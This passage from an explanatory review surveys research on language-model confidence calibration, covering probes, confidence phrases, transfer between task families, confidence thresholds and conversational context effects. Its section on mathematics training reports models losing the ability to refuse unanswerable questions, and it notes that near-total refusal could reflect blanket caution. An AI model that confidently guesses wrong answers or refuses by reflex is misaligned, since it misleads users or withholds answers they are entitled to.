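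This result is surprising because other probes failed to transfer between mathematics and factual recall. The network was trained on answers the model gave throughout its training, including many early mistakes, and Ni and colleagues think this broader range of answers helped. A network with the same design, trained only on answers from the finished model, had an ECE of 0.176 on the factual questions. That is worse than CoCal but much better than RLCR, so the early mistakes can't explain CoCal's whole advantage over RLCR.

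Damani and colleagues found the opposite order. On mathematics, their separate classifiers did about as well as RLCR or better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67, but on other subjects their AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.57, against 0.60 for RLCR. These classifiers were language models that read the finished solution, whereas CoCal uses activations. But a linear probe on activations ranked answers from other subjects no better than the classifiers did, with an AUROC of 0.53. The two studies therefore leave open whether it is better to train a model to state its confidence or to use a separate network to predict it.

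The studies also differ on how much RLCR reduces accuracy. In the tests by Ni and colleagues, mathematics accuracy was 53.9 per cent with RLCR and 63.8 per cent with correctness-only training. In the other three studies, this difference was about one percentage point or less.

### Confidence in words

People often prefer phrases such as "probably" or "fairly certain" to percentages. Such a phrase could still measure confidence if answers containing it were right equally often on every task. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, using seven models, including GPT-4o, and seven datasets ranging from school mathematics to law.

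They defined the confidence of a phrase as the accuracy of the answers that contain it. GPT-4o used "fairly certain" in 31 answers to questions from the StrategyQA dataset, and 20 of those answers were right, so the phrase had a confidence of 0.65. This is a recalibration map with phrases in place of numbers. Phrase values fitted on one dataset had an average ECE of 0.082 on new questions from that dataset and 0.177 on other datasets. The latter was slightly worse than the average ECE of 0.166 for the models' own stated percentages, which needed no fitting. For GPT-4o, percentages were better even when the phrase values came from the same dataset, with an ECE of 0.076 against 0.086 for phrases.

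The values changed mainly because the model's accuracy changed between datasets. The confidence of phrases had an average correlation of 0.76 with the model's overall accuracy on a dataset, so the same phrase tended to indicate higher confidence on an easy dataset than on a hard one. The order of the phrases also changed, with an average rank correlation of only 0.21 between datasets. Rare phrases could change the order by chance, since the accuracy of a phrase that occurs ten times has a standard error of up to 0.16, but the correlation was still 0.21 when the researchers counted only phrases that occurred at least 100 times. The order was more stable for more accurate models, though seven models are too few to measure this trend precisely.

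Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, rewrite the answer instead of retraining the model. Their method first estimates confidence from the answer's wording, its token probabilities or the agreement among 20 samples. It corrects this estimate with logistic scaling and looks up phrases that convey the corrected confidence. A language model then works those phrases into the answer. To score the result, three other language models rate how confident the new wording sounds. The same three models assigned the phrases their confidence values, so the scores may be better than human readers would give, although the models' ratings correlated well with human ratings (0.85).

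The researchers fitted the correction on one dataset and tested it on others, using five models. The table shows the average reduction in a version of ECE that allows for disagreement among readers, with sample agreement as the source of confidence:

| Correction fitted on | Tested on MMLU | Tested on SQuAD 2.0 | Tested on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50% | 31% | 34% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 30% | 59% | 50% |
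| TruthfulQA | 62% | 57% | 45% |

Every correction reduced the error on every dataset. On MMLU, the correction fitted on MMLU left an error of about 0.10, and the one fitted on TruthfulQA left about 0.12. The TruthfulQA correction had the larger percentage reduction, but it started from a larger error. The paper's percentages and absolute reductions imply starting errors of about 0.33 for the TruthfulQA correction and 0.21 for the MMLU correction, although both were tested on MMLU. On TruthfulQA, where the starting errors match, the correction fitted on SQuAD 2.0 did slightly better than the one fitted on TruthfulQA.

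Yeh and colleagues found that transfer worked best between datasets with similar overconfidence. When confidence was measured by sample agreement, the models were overconfident by 0.33 on both SQuAD 2.0 and TruthfulQA but by only 0.18 on MMLU, so the correction from MMLU was too weak for the other two. Since the models were overconfident on all three datasets, the experiment doesn't show what happens on a task where they are underconfident.

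Better-calibrated wording didn't always help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. When the method relied only on the original wording, in-domain calibration error fell by about 40 per cent, but AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, barely changed. On SQuAD 2.0, for example, it went from 0.50 to 0.49. When the method used agreement between sampled answers instead, AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.59, because the phrases carried information that the original answer didn't contain.

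## When a confidence error on one task changes answers on another

A language model with fixed weights (the numbers that training adjusts) retains nothing between separate prompts, so a confident wrong answer to a logic puzzle in one prompt can't change its answer to a history question in another.

Confidence errors on two benchmarks can be correlated because they share a cause, such as post-training that raised confidence everywhere. The models that were most overconfident on SciQ also tended to be the most overconfident on SAT-EN, but neither error caused the other. Testing for causal influence requires changing the error on one task and checking whether answers on the other change. For example, fitting a recalibration map to a model's confidence on logic puzzles removes the error there without changing any history answers. Retraining the model on logic puzzles may change its history answers,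 since the same weights produce both.

A confidence error on one task can change answers on another only through something the tasks share: the weights, a rule for when to answer, or a conversation that contains both questions.

### Confidence training across task families

*Confidence is Not Universal*, a paper by Jang, Choi and colleagues for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, is the most direct study of how this happens through a model's weights. The researchers trained models to state calibrated confidence on some tasks and tested them on others. Training on one reasoning task often improved calibration on other reasoning tasks, and accuracy stayed the same or rose. Training also carried over among tasks that mainly require retrieving or copying information. But training on either of these two families made both calibration and accuracy worse on the other.

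*Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025), a workshop paper from largely the same group, suggests how confidence training could change answers. The researchers trained models to state a numerical confidence without showing them examples of self-checking. The models began to write longer answers with checks when their confidence was low, and shorter ones when it was high. Accuracy and calibration improved on GSM8K and on other reasoning tasks, including MATH-500.

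If a model's confidence determines how much it checks its work, misplaced confidence can make it get more answers wrong. Suppose checking raises accuracy on hard mathematics problems from 60 to 75 per cent, and a model checks only when its confidence is below 0.8. If it has learned to state 0.95 on easy copying tasks and does the same on mathematics, it will skip the check and its accuracy will stay at 60 per cent. But fine-tuning on one kind of task can also damage other abilities, whatever the confidence labels are. Training on the same examples without the labels would help to separate the two explanations. If accuracy fell just as much, misplaced confidence would not be the cause.

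Jang and colleagues restored transfer between the families by splitting confidence into two parts. Reasoning uncertainty is doubt about whether the model has drawn the right conclusion. Evidence-location uncertainty is doubt about whether it has found the right information. Suppose a model must work out a company's sales growth from a long report, and it has a 0.6 chance of finding the right figures and a 0.95 chance of then calculating correctly. If wrong figures always lead to a wrong answer, its chance of being right is 0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57. (The multiplication is an illustration, not the paper's formula.) A mathematics problem states all its figures, so a model trained only on such problems may learn to rate the calculation alone and state 0.95 for the sales question. Once the two kinds of uncertainty were separated, supervised fine-tuning was enough to make calibration transfer.

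Research on search agents, which look for documents before they answer, also favours treating evidence separately. *DualStake* (2026) compared confidence in the evidence with confidence in the answer for four versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Confidence in the evidence was more reliable on average across eight question sets. Altering the model's activations at a single token had a much larger effect at the end of the evidence confidence than at the end of the answer, which suggests that answer confidence depends heavily on how the model has just rated its evidence. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* found that models with similar accuracy can differ sharply in calibration, depending on how they acquired it.

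It is less clear that there are exactly two families. Kale concluded from experiments with probes that confidence information doesn't carry over reliably between factual recall, logic and mathematics, which would put logic and mathematics in separate families. But *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) trained tool-using agents with a reward for both accuracy and calibration, and the improvement carried over to mathematical reasoning. RLCR training on HotpotQA likewise improved average calibration on a group of datasets that included mathematics.

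These two successes used reinforcement learning, whereas *Confidence is Not Universal* used supervised fine-tuning, so whether calibration transfers between the families may depend partly on the training method. The training questions may also matter, because a HotpotQA question requires a model both to find facts and to combine them, and so involves both kinds of uncertainty.

### Training for right answers and refusals elsewhere

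Ordinary training for accuracy can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated questions. Shi, Zhao and Song (*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, 2025) trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers. They then asked the models questions that have no answer and counted how often they refused by replying "I don't know". Refusals fell on all three test sets, including SelfAware, a set of factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?" Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30 per cent of unanswerable mathematics problems before the training and 8 per cent afterwards.

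In a second version of the training, the researchers replaced 10 per cent of the problems with unanswerable ones. OpenAI's o3-mini made these from ordinary problems, for instance by deleting a necessary figure. The table compares the two versions:

| Model | Refusals on unanswerable factual questions, standard → mixed training | Accuracy on GSM8K, standard → mixed training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.90 → 0.88 |
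| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.90 → 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.01 → 0.70 | 0.83 → 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.80 → 0.80 |

This is good evidence of causal influence through the weights, because the two versions differed only in their mathematics problems, yet the replies to factual questions changed greatly. It is weaker evidence that the models learned to judge what they know, because all the answerable test questions were about mathematics or physics. A model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would score 1.00 on SelfAware, so the 0.99 could reflect either good judgement or blanket caution.

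The reward itself doesn't encourage a model to withhold doubtful answers. A right answer earns 1 point if the question has an answer, a refusal earns 1 point if it has none, and everything else earns 0. Let u be the probability that the question has no answer, and p the chance that the model's answer is right if there is one. Then:

expected reward for answering = (1 − u) × p

expected reward for refusing = u

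Refusing is better than guessing only if u is greater than p ÷ (1 + p), which is 1/3 when p is 0.5. In the standard training every problem has an answer, so u is 0 and refusing is never better. In the mixed training, refusing can be better on questions that may be faulty. But if a question certainly has an answer, guessing is still better even when p is 0.05. A model could therefore learn to spot faulty questions perfectly and still be badly overconfident on hard ones. Shi and colleagues measured refusals rather than confidence, so their results don't show whether calibration changed.

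Training on more unanswerable problems also lowered accuracy on answerable ones. When unanswerable problems made up half of the training set, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems was about 0.45, compared with 0.55 when there were none. Faulty labels may explain some of this drop, since the researchers judged only 87 per cent of a sample of o3-mini's changes to be correct.

Two other studies confirm that rewarding correct answers tends to make models overconfident. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning gave much better calibration than reinforcement learning, even on data unlike the training data, but improved performance less. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), supervised fine-tuning cut the calibration error of Qwen3-4B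 from 0.163 to 0.034. The paper proposes another round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning to restore calibration.

### One threshold for several tasks

A shared decision rule can spread a confidence error without any training. Suppose a company shows users an answer only if the model's confidence is at least 0.8. On medical questions the model always states 0.9, so the company shows every answer, although only 60 per cent are right. On legal questions the model always states 0.75, so the company withholds every answer, although 92 per cent are right.

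Each error affects only its own task until the company changes the threshold that the tasks share. If it raises the threshold to 0.95 because of the wrong medical answers, it will also withhold answers to chemistry questions, where the model states 0.9 and is right 90 per cent of the time. A separate threshold or recalibration map for each task would prevent this.

Chhikara (2026), in *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, tested a shared rule on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, another set of questions that require several facts. Three models answered each question without documents and again after each of three batches of passages, stating their confidence each time. A controller returned the first answer with a confidence of at least 0.7, or nothing if no answer reached that level.

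Chhikara ran the controller on the same stored answers twice, once with raw confidence and once with confidence corrected by isotonic regression. Each model had one map for both datasets, fitted on answers given without documents, and three quarters of those answers came from HotpotQA. The table shows the change from raw to corrected confidence, in per cent:

| Model and dataset | Questions answered | Accuracy of returned answers | Questions answered correctly |
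|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4, HotpotQA | 100.0 → 55.7 | 42.1 → 83.1 | 42.1 → 46.3 |
| Mistral Small 4, MuSiQue | 99.7 → 7.3 | 15.9 → 45.5 | 15.9 → 3.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HotpotQA | 99.6 → 88.5 | 70.9 → 89.0 | 70.7 → 78.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MuSiQue | 91.4 → 36.0 | 49.9 → 80.3 | 45.6 → 28.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, HotpotQA | 99.9 → 95.0 | 60.9 → 79.9 | 60.9 → 75.9 |
| Qwen3-235B, MuSiQue | 95.4 → 65.3 | 43.7 → 59.5 | 41.7 → 38.8 |

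The correction made the returned answers more accurate in all six cases, but on MuSiQue it also reduced the number of questions the models answered correctly. Even after correction, with the same threshold of 0.7, Mistral's returned answers were right 83 per cent of the time on HotpotQA and 46 per cent on MuSiQue. Chhikara didn't fit a separate map for each dataset, so the experiment can't show how much of the loss on MuSiQue comes from sharing a map with HotpotQA.

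On MuSiQue's 605 questions, Mistral's right answers fell from about 96 to 20 after the correction, and its wrong answers fell from about 507 to 24. Leaving aside the resources used for retrieval, the corrected version is better if a wrong answer does more than about 0.16 times (76 ÷ 483) as much harm as a right answer does good.

The map also became less accurate as the models received more documents. It lowered ECE before retrieval and after the first two batches of documents, but raised it after the third for all three models. For Mistral, 2,293 of the 2,457 answers after the third batch had a raw confidence of at least 0.9. Their mean raw confidence was 0.930 and their accuracy 0.789, so they were overconfident by 0.14. The map lowered their mean confidence to 0.557, which made them underconfident by 0.23.

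The questions were the same throughout, so a change of subject can't explain this reversal. Without documents, high-confidence answers came mostly from memory and were often wrong. With all the passages available, Mistral's overall accuracy rose from about 32 to 76 per cent. The odds correction for a change in accuracy would raise the mean corrected confidence from 0.557 to about 0.89, which is 0.10 too high. This would roughly halve the error, but a map fitted on answers with documents would be safer.

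Fetching all three batches for every question gave more correct answers than either version of the controller, for every model and dataset. A confidence score estimates whether the current answer is right, not whether another document would help. On average, a new batch turned a wrong answer into a right one in 17.7 per cent of cases and a right answer into a wrong one in 3.6 per cent. The prepared passages included the ones with the answer, so real searches would probably help less. Using confidence to decide when to search can still reduce the number of searches where it suits the dataset. On TriviaQA, the method in *Know When You're Wrong* achieved 95 per cent of the possible gain in accuracy with 58 per cent of the retrievals.

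A model can also have its own confidence threshold for abstaining. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions and asked each one twice, allowing abstention only the second time. Calibrated token probabilities and stated confidence from the first round each strongly predicted whether a model abstained in the second, although stated confidence was worse at identifying correct answers.

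The researchers then changed the confidence signal directly in Gemma 3 27B. They took the difference between the model's average activations on 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence questions, all of which it had answered correctly, and added or subtracted this difference while it answered other questions. The model abstained on 7.0 to 66.5 per cent of questions, depending on the direction and strength of the change.

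This experiment is the best evidence that confidence affects whether a model answers. However, the researchers ranked questions by the gap between confidence in the best answer and confidence in abstaining, so the added activations may partly represent a readiness to abstain. The experiment also used only one set of questions. Adding the same activations while the model answers mathematics questions would show whether different tasks share this signal.

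### Earlier questions in the same conversation

There is little direct evidence that confidence errors spread within a conversation. A controlled experiment would keep an earlier question and its answer fixed, change only the stated confidence (say, from 95 to 55 per cent), and then ask a question from another benchmark. The closest studies vary something else, such as whether there is an earlier question.

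Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, gave five reasoning models the same problems alone and as the second problem in a chat, after an independent one. On GPQA Diamond, the models reasoned much less in the chat, and all of them lost some accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy, alone → second in chat (per cent) | Reasoning tokens, alone → second in chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1 → 83.8 | 12,364 → 4,722 |
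| Gemma 4 31B | 84.1 → 78.5 | 3,638 → 1,353 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.3 → 72.5 | 10,762 → 4,476 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 89.6 → 88.7 | 12,927 → 3,334 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 81.6 → 73.2 | 11,121 → 4,669 |

A one-point drop is about two questions, so the smallest differences are weak evidence on their own. But accuracy also fell for all five models on a set of olympiad problems, by 0.3 to 7.5 points. Reasoning became shorter on those problems too, except for Kimi's, which became slightly longer.

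An earlier confidence error can't be the main cause of the changed answers, because irrelevant text had a similar effect. When a long passage of Shakespeare came before the question, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell to 57.6 per cent. The extra text seems to make models stop checking sooner. When the last 64 tokens were removed from stretches of Qwen3-32B's reasoning and the model continued from there, it finished within the next 64 tokens in 21 per cent of cases without extra text, and in 46 per cent with 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text in the prompt. Extra text also raised the confidence the model stated in the same partial solutions. Context can therefore create a confidence error, but this test doesn't show that higher confidence made the model stop.

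*LLM Task Interference* (2024) switched between tasks within a conversation but didn't vary confidence. It found that a history of questions from one task could lower accuracy on another, such as classifying film reviews, and that the effect varied between models.

Earlier mistakes can also affect later answers, at least within one task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models made more mistakes in later turns when the conversation contained more of their own errors. Larger models showed this effect too, but it disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering. *Pigeonholing* (2026) measured how often models solved each problem with and without errors in the conversation. For GPT-4.1, the rank correlation between the two success rates was 0.13 after two earlier wrong answers, so the model could fail even on problems it usually solved. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the correlation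 was 0.73.

Feedback can shift confidence without making it more accurate. In a memory test in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), models rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Corrective feedback multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 0.86, which would lower a 50 per cent chance to 46 per cent. An answer's correctness did not significantly predict its rating, so the feedback seems to have made the models more cautious in general.

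*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) comes closest to connecting earlier results, confidence and later decisions. Models chose whether to accept a series of contracts in which failure was costly, with their earlier choices and results still in the prompt. Many models didn't learn from this record, but the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 became less overconfident and earned considerably more. All the contracts belonged to one scenario, so the study doesn't show whether failures at programming, for instance, would make a model more careful about history questions.
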